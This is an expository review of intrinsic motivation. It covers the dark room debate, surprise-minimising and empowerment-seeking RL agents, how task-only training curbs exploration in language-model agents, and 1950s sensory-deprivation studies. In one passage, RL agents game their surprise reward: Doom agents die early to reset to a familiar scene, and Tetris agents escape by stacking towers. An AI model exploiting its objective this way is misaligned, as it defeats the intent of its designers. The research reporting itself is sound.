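Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, point out that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, so it need not drive an agent that avoids surprise to leave. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". Similarly, a thirsty person who predicts drinking can remove the error by finding water or by predicting something else, and changing the prediction may be easier.

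Sun and Firestone compare Friston's reply to an explanation given by the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who said that people talk to themselves because it is "self-reinforcement". The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that this kind of explanation could cover anything. Sun and Firestone think that "we predict that we won't stay in dark rooms" has the same weakness. Either people make no such prediction, or one can invent a similar prediction for any behaviour.

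In *Controlled Optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark respond that organisms hold *optimistic predictions*, such as an expectation of adequate blood sugar even during a famine. The brain gives each prediction a *precision*, or degree of confidence. It acts to fulfil the predictions it is confident in and revises the others. A hunger striker can refuse food because a political expectation temporarily has more precision than the bodily one. They add that people favour situations where they expect their prediction errors to keep falling, which closely resembles a reward for learning progress.

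In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone imagine a "Homeostatic Room" with a perfect drip and thermostat. People would still want to leave, even though all their bodily predictions come true there. Sun and Firestone also argue that a prediction counts as optimistic only if the person wants it to come true, so explaining behavior by optimistic predictions still relies on desires. And people often act against their predictions, as when someone who expects to drink too much on a night out asks friends to prevent it.

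Optimistic predictions explain why a hungry animal looks for food instead of getting used to hunger. Explaining why an agent would leave the Homeostatic Room requires further predictions about friends, hikes and so on. Van de Cruys and colleagues say the theory makes specific predictions once someone has described the organism and its surroundings. That would answer the charge that the theory is empty, but only if researchers can measure the precisions before seeing what the organism does.

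Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, take a different approach. Leaving the room raises surprise now, but what the agent learns outside lets it avoid more surprise later. They propose that agents minimise *expected free energy*, which in a common form is

$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \tilde p(o)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x \mid o)\,\|\,q(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $\tilde p(o)$ is the probability of an observation under the agent's fixed expectations, and $q(x)$ and $q(x \mid o)$ are its beliefs about the hidden state of the world before and after the observation. The subtracted part is the information the agent expects to gain. A dark room with nothing to discover offers none, so a more informative place can have a lower $G$ even if it is more surprising.

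Seth and colleagues say that the information term arises naturally from the mathematics. This is hard to reconcile with a paper their reply cites, *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), in which three of the four, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, argue that the natural way to extend free energy into the future actively discourages exploration. The usual justification for $G$, as described in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), is that agents minimise free energy, so they must expect to minimise it in future, and must therefore minimise $G$. The last step does not follow if there are other ways to extend free energy into the future.

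An agent that minimises $G$ would leave the dark room, and researchers can test its behaviour in detail. But it leaves because its objective rewards information, and avoiding surprise does not by itself imply that reward. Sun and Firestone also ask how far ahead the agent looks, since a long enough horizon could justify almost any behaviour. Even a long horizon does not easily explain why a dying patient would take one last exciting trip. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail.

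### A surprise avoider that plays Tetris

Thornton's raw-frequency agent, which has no built-in expectations, now exists as software. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL* (short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning), reward an agent for being in states like those it has already seen in the current episode:

$$r_t = \log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)$$

The numbers $\theta_{t-1}$ summarise the episode so far. The policy takes them as input, so it can account for how its actions will change what counts as familiar.

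One test was Tetris on a board four cells wide and ten high. The agent tracks how often each cell has held a block. If a cell has been empty 90% of the time, finding it empty gives a reward of $\ln 0.9$, or −0.11, and finding it full gives $\ln 0.1$, or −2.3. Since new blocks keep falling, the agent can keep the board familiar only by clearing rows. After training, it played almost perfectly and never let the blocks reach the top, matching an agent trained on the game's own reward. Agents with the ICM and RND curiosity rewards built increasingly varied piles and played worse as training went on.

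SMiRL agents also learned to dodge fireballs in Doom. Simulated humanoids trained with SMiRL learned to keep their balance at a cliff edge and on a pedestal while objects were thrown at them, whereas humanoids trained to seek novelty jumped off.

In a calm world, the same reward gives an agent no reason to do anything. Nothing in the ten-fork maze moves unless the agent does, so waiting at the entrance is an ideal policy. Berseth and colleagues estimated how much an agent could gain by avoiding or seeking surprise in different games. They compared the entropy (average surprise) of the states each agent visited with that of a random policy:

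| Game | SMiRL minus random | RND minus random |
|---|---|---|
| Assault | −56.9 | +11.3 |
| Tetris | −11.9 | +1.5 |
| Space Invaders | −10.2 | +1.9 |
| Gravitar | −26.5 | +30.8 |
| Berzerk | −2.9 | +17.2 |

In Tetris, random play already produces nearly as much disorder as novelty-seeking does, so playing well means reducing it. In Berzerk, SMiRL can hardly improve on random play. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly in most Atari games for this reason.

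Disruption alone did not ensure useful behaviour, because the agents found a way to escape it. In Doom, they learned to die as soon as possible, which returned them to a familiar starting scene. Burda and colleagues' curious agents avoided death because it had this same effect. Berseth and colleagues had to make the Doom player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the researchers cleared the board after each loss but continued the episode, so that the agent could not escape by quickly stacking a tower. The useful play therefore depended partly on blocking these escapes, which worked like a dark room.

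Another test is relevant to Seth and colleagues' claim about the long run. In a haunted house, enemies chased the agent but could not follow it into a safe room. To reach the room, the agent had to search for doors that moved between episodes, and searching raised surprise at first. An agent trained with SMiRL alone did not explore enough to find the room. With an added bonus based on visit counts, it learned to search for the doors and accept more surprise early on in return for less later. Avoiding long-term surprise can therefore make exploration worthwhile, but this agent needed a separate reward to discover that.

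### Choosing whether to seek or avoid surprise

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that chooses a motive for each episode. It receives either SMiRL's reward or the negative of it, and afterwards scores the choice by

$$f = \left|\frac{H_{\text{agent}} - H_{\text{random}}}{H_{\text{random}}}\right|$$

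where each $H$ is the entropy of the states visited in an episode. If random movement gives an entropy of 20, avoiding surprise lowers it to 18 and seeking surprise raises it to 30, the scores are 0.1 and 0.5. The agent will mostly seek surprise, while occasionally retrying the alternative. A random policy does not respond to anything it observes, so Hugessen and colleagues take a large difference from it as a sign of control.

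Each agent trained with five seeds and no task reward, and was then tested on the task. In a still maze, the pure surprise avoider stood in place, as the theory predicts. The surprise seeker and the adaptive agent consistently reached the goal. In Tetris, the adaptive agent settled on avoiding surprise and survived the full 200 steps.

Another environment contained butterflies that moved at random until the agent caught them. On a large map, the adaptive agent learned to avoid surprise and caught more than half of them. On a small map, an agent could catch most of the butterflies by moving at random. Seeking and avoiding surprise changed entropy by about the same amount there, and the adaptive agent settled on seeking it, which meant leaving the butterflies alone. This conflicts with the paper's summary, which reports high task scores for the agent in all the purpose-built environments. In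 further tests on the large map, the agent avoided butterflies when they were very dense and switched back and forth at medium densities.

Results on standard games were also mixed. In a simplified version of Freeway, the adaptive agent scored about as well as one trained on the game's reward. It also did respectably in the original Atari version, where the surprise-avoiding agent scored zero. In simplified versions of Seaquest and Space Invaders, controlling entropy was largely unrelated to playing well.

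The rule finds the kind of surprise an agent can influence, and that surprise may be irrelevant to the task. A noisy TV with a remote control should attract the agent, because watching it would raise entropy far above the random level. In a motionless maze with every door jammed, all the entropies are zero and the formula is undefined.

### Empowerment where actions change little

Empowerment rewards an agent for having many outcomes it can control. If no action changes anything, empowerment is zero everywhere, and the agent has no more guidance than one that never receives extrinsic reward. If a few places offer some control, the agent may stay in whichever one it knows gives it the most control.

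Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, observed this in a grid world with deadly lava and slippery ice. An agent that kept its model in a table and sought only empowerment never left its starting state in 10,000 steps. The likely reason is that its model initially predicts the same outcomes for every action in an untried state, so unknown places seem to offer no control. Staying put was passivity, since moving would have taught the agent something. An agent rewarded for information gain explored most thoroughly but often slid into the lava. An agent given the sum of both rewards explored most of the grid with fewer deaths per new state found.

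A second agent, which learned its own representation from images, explored its starting room but did not leave it. In predictable worlds, it stayed in a "comfort zone" away from obstacles. Where walls or balls moved at random, it moved continuously to keep many options available. SMiRL similarly becomes active only when something disturbs it.

An agent can also overlook control that takes more than one step. Belikov gives the example of an agent that chooses 0 or 1 twice, and only then sees whether its choices differed. If it chooses at random and forgets its first choice, it can't predict the result from either action alone, so its one-step empowerment is zero at both steps. But the two actions together determine the result, so they carry one bit of information about it.

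## How narrow training tasks teach language-model agents not to explore

Curiosity rewards, empowerment and surprise avoidance all give an agent something to pursue besides its task. Agents built on language models usually have no such extra goal. The model reads a description of its situation, writes an action such as "open drawer 2", and then reads what happened. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning and reward them only for completing tasks. If an agent can complete its training tasks without gathering new information, the training may teach it not to explore.

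### Four boxes

Suppose a prize worth 1 point lies in one of four boxes. An agent can open only one box, but it can pay 0.1 points to look inside all four first. These are its average returns:

| Where the prize is | Open box A at once | Look, then open |
|---|---|---|
| Always in box A | 1 | 0.9 |
| In a random box each time | 0.25 | 0.9 |

An agent that always finds the prize in box A learns to choose that box without looking first, while an agent whose prize moves learns to give up some reward to look. The first environment offers enough reward, and the agent's choice of box matters. It lacks only variety, because the prize is always in the same place. Going straight to box A is the best policy there, but if the prize later starts to move, the agent earns 0.25 on average when it could have earned 0.9 by looking first.

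A little variety does not prevent this. If the prize is in box A with probability $p$, opening box A immediately earns an average reward of $p$, so looking first gives a higher average only when $p$ is below 0.9. If the prize is somewhere else once in 20 attempts, the agent still does best by never looking, even though it occasionally fails.

Many language-model agents learn through GRPO, which scores each attempt relative to the others in its group and can magnify a small penalty. If one attempt in a group of eight looks first and the other seven go straight to the prize, the one that looked gets an advantage of −2.65. It would get almost the same advantage if looking lowered its reward by only 0.001 points, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

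The habit is also slow to reverse. Suppose training has cut the chance of looking to 1% per attempt by the time the prize starts to move. In about 92% of groups of eight, every attempt will then open box A, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from.

Unlike the example, many real tasks reward only success and don't penalize extra steps. Looking then reduces the agent's reward only indirectly, by using up a limited number of steps or giving the agent more chances to make a mistake. Training might still gradually remove the habit of looking, but we can't predict how fast from the example.

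Ndousse and colleagues had already seen something similar in a simple game, where their solo agents learned to stop after one tile because wrong guesses were penalized.

Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* that agents for video games and navigation have reached superhuman level from a poor starting policy. A language model, by contrast, starts with strong expectations about which actions make sense, so reinforcement learning mostly refines what it already does. In one coding test, the starting model solved 69% of the problems at least once in 2,048 attempts, while the best existing training method tested ended at 64%. The agent reached 73% when it had to write a strategy before each action, with extra randomness in the strategies and reviews of failed ones. The usual limit therefore comes at least partly from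 how the agent searches during training.

### Measuring exploration without a task

Success rates don't measure exploration, because an agent that already knows where to find its target will succeed without exploring. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) therefore measured exploration separately in *Look Before You Leap*. They used three text environments: ALFWorld, where an agent handles household objects; ScienceWorld, where it runs simple experiments; and TextCraft, where it gathers materials and works out how to combine them.

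For each environment, their program reads the simulator's internal state and lists $M$ checkpoints, which are places to visit, objects to find and actions that work. Coverage is the share of these that the agent reaches in a run $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{ECC}(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[c_i \in \tau]$$

The indicator is 1 if checkpoint $c_i$ appears in the run and 0 if it doesn't. An object counts once it appears in the reply to one of the agent's actions, so the agent can't score by guessing that a kitchen contains a fridge. An action counts once the agent has carried it out successfully.

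Ye and colleagues gave each agent up to 100 steps and no task. The prompt asked it to explore systematically and warned it not to assume how any action behaves, but let it stop whenever it considered its exploration complete. They tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, before and after GRPO training that rewarded only finished tasks. The table gives coverage, with the average number of steps in brackets:

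| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextCraft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.3% (37) | 32.1% (63) | 15.2% (51) | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, task-only training | 11.2% (12) | 15.4% (7) | 11.3% (9) | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.5% (19) | 29.3% (88) | 20.6% (22) | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, task-only training | 32.8% (36) | 12.9% (43) | 10.8% (15) | 18.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.3% (25) | 38.7% (51) | 57.6% (31) | 49.3% |
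| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.8% (62) | 89.3% (98) | 82.5% (97) | 89.5% |

Task-only training lowered coverage in all six comparisons, and in five of them the runs also became much shorter. Early stopping probably explains most of the loss in those five. After training, Qwen2.5-7B stopped after about seven of its 100 steps in ScienceWorld. In the sixth comparison, Qwen3-4B took nearly twice as many steps in ALFWorld as before training but found slightly less, so its extra steps must have mostly repeated what it had already explored.

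In one ALFWorld bedroom, a model trained only on tasks looked around once and wrote "done", with zero coverage. It then wrote a general description of household environments, in which it mentioned needing to explore to learn more. A model trained partly on exploration took 49 steps in the same room and reached 87% coverage. It discovered that it could carry only one object at a time and had to pick an object up before examining it.

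That bedroom also suggests another explanation for the results. Task-only training always supplied a goal, so a prompt without one was unfamiliar. The trained models may have become worse at following open-ended instructions while still gathering information when a task called for it.

Behaviour on actual tasks is therefore a useful check. Ye and colleagues compared failed attempts by an agent trained only on tasks with those by an agent also trained on exploration. The task-only agent had a repeated-action rate of 63.4%, compared with 24.9% for the other agent. Information-seeking made up 1.0% of its actions, compared with 7.5%, and its error-recovery rate was 0.0%, compared with 20.1%. When asked to cool a mug in one kitchen, the task-only agent spent its last five steps trying to use the fridge while standing somewhere else, and got the reply "Nothing happens" each time.

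These rates fit the idea that task-only training discourages exploration, but they do not include the untrained model, which may have repeated itself just as often. The two agents also failed on different sets of tasks, so their failures may have differed in kind.

### Does the information help?

Ye and colleagues also tested whether exploration was useful. Each model wrote notes on what it had found, and the same untrained Qwen3-4B agent then attempted tasks using those notes. Claude Opus 4.5's notes raised the agent's success rate by 8.6 percentage points on average, and GPT-4.1's raised it by 2.0. Each small model's notes lowered it.

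Coverage did not always predict the value of the notes. Qwen3-4B's own notes lowered its score by 2.2 points before task-only training and by only 0.8 afterwards, although its coverage had fallen by a third. Both sets of notes probably contained too little to be useful. In a further ALFWorld test, notes from just ten steps of exploration made the agent perform worse, even when they came from a model trained to explore.

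### Rewarding agents for looking

If training tasks give no reason to look, a developer can add one. Ye and colleagues mixed two kinds of attempt during GRPO training. Five out of six had a task and earned a reward for completing it. The sixth had no task, and its reward was coverage. They compared the resulting agents on tasks, both with and without a period of exploration beforehand:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, straight to the task | Qwen2.5-7B, exploring first | Qwen3-4B, straight to the task | Qwen3-4B, exploring first |
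|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 24.2% | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Exploration only | 39.0% | 43.1% | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Tasks only | 68.4% | 67.4% | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Both | 70.9% | 73.1% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Exploration training raised task success even when agents were not rewarded for completing tasks, presumably because they learned which commands work. Adding it to task training raised success by 2.5 and 3.3 points, even when agents didn't explore before starting a task. Agents trained on both gained about two more points when they explored first, while agents trained only on tasks gained nothing from the chance to explore.

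Performance depends on the balance between the two rewards. On ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B reached 84.6% when trained on tasks alone and 90.5% with the five-to-one mixture, but only 60.9% with ten exploration attempts for every task. Ye and colleagues chose five to one because it did best in this comparison, so the ALFWorld gain may be slightly overstated.

They also changed ALFWorld in ways that resemble moving the prize. One version put objects in different places, another added conditions such as a closed lid, and a third added similar-looking objects. The agent with task-only training succeeded much less often in these versions. The success rate of the agent trained on both rewards fell least when it explored first.

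This is good evidence that rewarding exploration helps, but it does not test the four-box explanation directly. The example compares a narrow set of tasks with a varied one, while Ye and colleagues compared different rewards on the same tasks.

Their coverage reward also needs a simulator that can list everything worth finding, and no such list exists for a real website or office. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) instead adds a penalty that pushes the agent to cover more states within an attempt, while the task reward keeps this exploration relevant to the task.

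Wide coverage isn't always useful, and *Clearing the Fog* (2026) tries to separate useful exploration from waste. If $E$ is the amount of exploration in an attempt and $R$ is its reward, the useful part is $R \cdot E$ and the wasted part is $(1-R) \cdot E$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\mathrm{Eff} = (2R - 1)\,E$$

When $R$ can only be 0 or 1, the measure counts every look as useful if the attempt succeeds and as wasted if it fails. An agent that searched sensibly and then dropped the mug would get a negative score. The measure doesn't show which discoveries the agent used.

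### Which training environments transfer best

Another approach is to keep the task reward and choose better environments. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained each Llama-3.1-8B agent in one of four environments and tested it in the others. The environments were ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, WebShop (a simulated online shop) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck).

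They measured two properties of each environment. *Information richness* is the average number of characters in what the agent reads at each step. *Planning complexity* is the average number of steps per attempt, with every failure counted as 50 steps. The last column of this table, calculated from their success rates, is the average change in the three environments the agent had not trained in:

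| Training environment | Characters per step | Steps per attempt | Change in success elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 points |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 points |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 points |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 points |

Training in any of the four environments made the agent worse on other tasks, and the two environments that scored well on both measures did the least harm. Another table in the paper gives a lower figure for ALFWorld-trained agents on WebShop, which would make the loss from ALFWorld training larger but not change the ranking. Realism did not help much. ALFWorld looks far more like ScienceWorld than Sokoban does, yet training on ALFWorld cut success in ScienceWorld from 18.0% to 10.0%, while training on Sokoban cut it to 13.0%.

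Four environments are too few to establish that richness and complexity are the cause, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative. They ruled out one simple alternative, that agents forget more when they learn more. With twice as much training, the Sokoban agent improved by 68 points on its own task, more than the ALFWorld agent had on its own, and still ranked ahead of the ALFWorld agent in other environments.

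They then tested richness by adding irrelevant detail to the text. In half of the training attempts, an agent in ALFWorld might read that the wall was blue, or that a monitor was showing a shopping page. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same. They ran this test from two starting models. V1 had already had a little training on WebShop, and V2 had learned from example attempts in ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. These are the success rates without and with the added detail:

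| Start and training environment | On ALFWorld | On WebShop | On Sokoban | On ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1, ALFWorld | – | 15.2 → 23.8 | 14.0 → 11.2 | – |
| V1, WebShop | 10.8 → 17.8 | – | 12.8 → 11.0 | – |
| V1, Sokoban | 20.5 → 21.2 | 15.0 → 24.8 | – | – |
| V2, ALFWorld | – | 30.5 → 30.3 | 9.8 → 11.0 | 10.0 → 12.5 |
| V2, WebShop | 17.0 → 25.8 | – | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.8 → 15.5 |
| V2, Sokoban | 20.8, up from 20.0 | 34.0 → 37.0 | – | 13.0 → 13.0 |

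Success rose in 11 of the 15 comparisons, fell in three and stayed the same in one. The paper reports relative gains of 33% to 43% for V1, but the gains calculated from its own success rates are 20% to 30%. The added detail helped overall, though the gains varied widely, and in most cases it only made the drop from the starting success rate smaller. On WebShop, for example, V1 started at 34.4%, and the ALFWorld agent was still more than ten points below that.

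None of this measures exploration. An agent may do better in a new environment because it reads the text more carefully, without looking for more information. In the four-box example, painting the wall blue would not make looking worthwhile. The added detail gives the agent practice at ignoring irrelevant information, which could well help in an unfamiliar environment but is a different skill from searching.

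### When narrow training helps elsewhere

Training in one environment can improve average performance in others. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study with two sizes of Qwen2.5 and five environments. Average success in the unseen environments rose by 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger.

The two studies found opposite effects even for the same pair of environments. After training on ALFWorld, the larger Qwen model improved on WebShop from 28.6% to 34.3%, while Liu and colleagues' V1 agent fell from 34.4% to 15.2%. This may be because the models come from different families. It may also be because V1 had just learned WebShop, starting from almost zero, and a newly acquired skill may be easier to lose. Neither study separates these explanations.

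Xi and colleagues did find one sharp drop, after training on BabyAI, a grid world that lists the valid actions at every step. The larger model's success on WebShop fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to depend on the list. This would closely match the four boxes, since an agent that always receives the options never has to find out what they are. But this explanation can't be complete, because the same training nearly doubled the smaller model's success on WebShop, from 15.3% to 28.4%.

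They also describe an agent trained on ALFWorld that got stuck when it had to answer questions with a search engine. It kept sending nearly the same query and getting the same results. An agent trained on searching also failed at first, but then made its queries more specific until it found the answer. On average, though, training on ALFWorld lowered the larger model's success rate at this task only slightly, from 31.2% to 29.6%.

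When Xi and colleagues trained the smaller model on easy BabyAI tasks, its attempts shrank from 10.8 steps to 4.2 while its success rate rose from 62% to 87%, which they call efficient exploration. Taking fewer steps is an improvement when an agent knows its environment and has a goal. In Ye and colleagues' test, the agents' only goal was to find things out, so stopping after seven steps was a failure.

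### Varied environments

The four-box example implies that varied training should keep agents exploring. In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) come closest to trying this on a large scale. They built 1,978 environments, each a database with a set of tools for reading or changing it. An agent can't know what a new database contains, so it has to run queries to find out, much as it would have to look for a prize that moves.

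As the number of training environments grew from zero to 1,978, the average score on parts of existing benchmarks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The steepest gains came between 10 and 500 environments. On tasks that required searching the web, the success rate rose from 7% to 47%. More environments may also have meant more practice tasks, so variety might not explain the whole improvement.

Dong and colleagues also found that the model's entropy, or the spread of its choices, grew during training. They take this as a sign that the agent kept exploring instead of settling into a few routines. This is weak evidence for the four-box account. They did not report the entropy of an agent trained in only a few environments for comparison. Also, entropy measures how varied an agent's actions are, not how much it finds out, and it was high in Moalla and colleagues' collapsed agents too.

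A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on fixed layouts and another on varied ones, for the same number of attempts, and then measure each copy's coverage in an environment new to both. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues made that comparison.

### Predicting what an action will do

What an agent learns before reinforcement learning can matter too. Developers often start by training the model to imitate recorded attempts, so it learns to predict the actions but not the environment's responses. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict both, using 50,000 recordings of work at a computer's command line. They then gave these models, and models trained to predict only actions, the same GRPO training.

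Before GRPO, the two kinds of model performed about equally well. Afterwards they differed. The table shows results on 89 command-line tasks, where pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds:

| Model | Predicted during imitation | One attempt | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Actions only | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Actions and replies | 7.2% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Actions only | 12.3% | 23.6% |
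| Qwen3-8B | Actions and replies | 11.0% | 27.0% |

The larger model became less reliable on a single attempt but solved more tasks when given 16 attempts. The 3.4-point gain is just under twice its standard error, so it is suggestive at best.

Predicting replies also kept the model's entropy higher through GRPO, mainly in the later parts of each command, such as options and file paths. Zhang and colleagues raised the ordinary 8B model's entropy to match, but this did not close the gap, so the extra variety from predicting replies seems to have been in useful places. They also found that training a model only to imitate actions made it worse at predicting the computer's replies than it had been before this training.

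These results concern how much an agent's attempts differ from each other, which is different from whether it looks for information within an attempt. In the four-box example with a moving prize, an agent that guesses at random without looking has a 25% chance of success on one attempt, but about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16). Predicting replies could still help an agent decide what to check, though the experiment did not measure that.

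### Stronger models

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, covered 89.5% of the checkpoints in Ye and colleagues' test, so not all language models explore poorly. Anthropic has not published the model's training tasks, and we can't tell from this result whether the high coverage came from the model's size, more varied training or something else. The test environments are also several years old, so many of their commands may already have been in a large model's training data.

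Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. People could solve all of the games, but the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. Stronger systems have appeared since. The games also require planning, so we can't tell from the low scores how much of the difficulty lay in exploration.

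*ExplorationBench* (2026) tested ten leading systems in two invented worlds with unfamiliar rules. The systems sometimes learned the rules by experimenting, but they did not always use what they had found. Their rankings in the two worlds were only weakly correlated (0.35, where 1 would mean the same order in both), and with ten systems a correlation that low could easily arise by chance. Exploration may therefore not be a single skill, in which case it would be risky to generalise from tests in household simulators.

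Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) doubt that such behaviour deserves to be called curiosity. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, they argue that current agents vary their actions without improving a model of the environment, since the language model's weights stay fixed while it works. For them, a curious agent predicts how its environment will respond, chooses actions that should improve those predictions, and keeps what it learns after the text of the episode is gone. Exploration has a lower standard. An agent with fixed weights has explored if it looks into the four boxes and reads where the prize is, even if it keeps nothing afterwards. Amayuelas and colleagues leave open whether learning from the text the model is reading could meet part of their standard.

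An agent that has explored well can still fail if the environment then changes. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) tests this by changing the rules partway through without telling the agent, as if someone had moved the prize out of box A after the agent had learned to find it there. The agent has to notice that its actions now produce different results, and then explore again. Current language-model agents struggle with this.

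## What people do when deprived of stimulation

Artificial agents seek novelty or control only because a designer or a training task gave them a reason to, whereas people already have such motives. In the 1950s, psychologists began to study these motives by taking away nearly everything a volunteer could see, hear or do. The results are hard to interpret because volunteers lying in a bare cubicle were also confined, alone and perhaps expecting something strange to happen, and any of these might explain their behavior.

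### The McGill experiments

In 1951 Donald Hebb obtained a grant from the Defense Research Board of Canada, according to Scientific American's *The Modern Condition*. The project had two practical aims, as Zubek (1972), in *Efectos conductuales y fisiológicos de la privación senso-perceptiva prolongada*, explains. One was to understand "brainwashing", a word coined during the Korean War, and the other was to understand why people who watch a radar screen for hours stop noticing things. (John Zubek ran a later isolation laboratory at the University of Manitoba and was reviewing some twenty years of this research.)

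Bexton, Heron and Scott published the first report in 1954, on 22 male students who earned $20 a day for lying on a bed in a small, dimly lit room. Macmillan's textbook illustration *Sensory Deprivation*, based on a 1957 article by Heron, shows the arrangement. A translucent visor let in light but no shapes, a U-shaped pillow and the noise of a fan and air conditioner masked other sounds, and cotton gloves with long cardboard cuffs limited touch. The students got up only for meals and the bathroom. Some lasted six days, while others quit after one despite the pay, according to *Twilight of the Brain*, a report in Time magazine.

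Hebb had mentioned volunteers who kept asking for an old stock-market report. Bexton studied such requests more systematically, using recordings that hardly anyone would choose to hear: parts of stock-market reports, soap-opera commercials and religious sermons for children. The volunteers asked for more of these recordings in the second half of their stay than in the first.

The increase in requests is more informative than the requests themselves. Anyone with nothing to do might play a children's sermon once out of curiosity, but the novelty should wear off, so growing demand suggests that the volunteers' need for stimulation was growing. However, Zubek describes no comparison group for this result, so we can't rule out that people got used to asking.

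### Darkness, blur and repetition

The students in the McGill room received plenty of light and sound, but the light had no shapes in it and the sound never changed. *Sensory Deprivation*, a psychiatric review, distinguishes three methods researchers had used: reducing the intensity of stimulation, reducing its patterning, and imposing a fixed structure on it.

Zubek uses "sensory deprivation" only for the first method, which uses darkness, silence and gloves, and calls the McGill method "perceptual deprivation". In the strictest version of sensory deprivation, the volunteer floats naked in slowly moving water at 34.5°C, wearing an opaque mask, and can bear it for about eight hours at most. Later studies of boredom used monotony instead, such as repeating one film clip for an hour. The clip has normal shapes and sounds, but after a few repeats the viewer knows exactly what comes next.

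Constant meaningless input seems to disturb thinking more than very little input does. Zubek's laboratory gave the same mental tests to people who spent a week in either unpatterned light and noise or darkness and silence. Unpatterned light and noise lowered scores in arithmetic, verbal fluency, abstract reasoning and several other skills, while darkness and silence lowered only the recall and recognition of nonsense syllables. The unpatterned condition also slowed the brain's alpha rhythm more, by 1.21 cycles per second compared with 0.85. (This rhythm normally runs at around ten cycles per second and slows when people are drowsy.) The two sets of test scores came from separate experiments, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

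By another measure, people found the two conditions equally hard to bear. About a third of the Manitoba volunteers quit early in both.

### Choosing lights in the dark

Someone who asks to hear a sermon may want a human voice, a change of any kind, or something they don't already know. Jones, Wilkinson and Braden (1961) tried to separate some of these possibilities by keeping volunteers in darkness and letting them call up series of lights that differed in how predictable they were. In this and later experiments, which Zubek considers the most rigorous on the subject, Jones and colleagues varied the information, complexity and fluctuation of the series.

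Information here means the average surprise of the next light, in bits. Suppose each light is red or green, and someone who knows the pattern can predict the next colour with probability $p$. The average information in each light is then

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Information differs from fluctuation, which is how much the lights change, as these invented series illustrate:

| Series | How often the colour changes | Information per light |
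|---|---|---|
| Always red | Never | 0 bits |
| Red and green in strict alternation | Every time | 0 bits |
| Alternation that fails one time in ten | 90% of the time | 0.47 bits |
| Each colour chosen by coin toss | Half the time | 1 bit |

A person who wanted only change should prefer strict alternation, while one who wanted information should prefer the coin tosses. According to Zubek's summary, Jones concluded from the whole series of experiments that people worked for information more than for complexity or fluctuation. Their response rate rose linearly with the length of deprivation for at least two days. They also seemed to aim for an intermediate level of information, since both too much and too little motivated them to act.

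Preferring the coin tosses looks like the noisy-TV failure, because people soon have nothing left to learn from random colours. People who aren't kept in a dark laboratory can behave this way too. Modirshanechi and colleagues' participants kept returning to a region of random pictures.

Volunteers deprived of stimulation differ from an agent stuck on a noisy TV in two important ways. The noisy TV is a problem because it keeps the agent from something better, but a volunteer in a dark room has nothing better to do. Also, a reward for prediction error has no upper limit and doesn't grow when the agent has gone without it, whereas Jones's volunteers responded more after longer deprivation and could have too much information. Their behavior is closer to hunger than to a wish to learn, and it fits Hebb's idea of a best level of arousal. A stronger test would offer a random series alongside one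 with a hidden but learnable pattern. Someone seeking knowledge should work on the learnable series and then leave both, while someone seeking arousal should drift back to the random one.

In two other experiments, volunteers deprived of stimulation for 8 or 24 hours pressed a button for meaningless sights and sounds more often than people who had not been deprived. They pressed more for sights than for sounds. But after three hours of deprivation, people would also press a button to shorten the experiment, and they pressed more when each success took off more time. People may therefore have sought lights and sermons partly because they wanted to escape the situation and had no other way to do it.

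*Boredom and curiosity* compares boredom and curiosity to hunger and appetite. *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* tried to distinguish the two motives by how they feel, using a task in which people could avoid a monotonous option by choosing a more variable one. Participants rated the task as strongly unpleasant and not very arousing, similar to their ratings of imagined boredom, but rated imagined curiosity as pleasant and arousing. At least in this task, people probably chose variety to escape monotony, not because the alternative was interesting.

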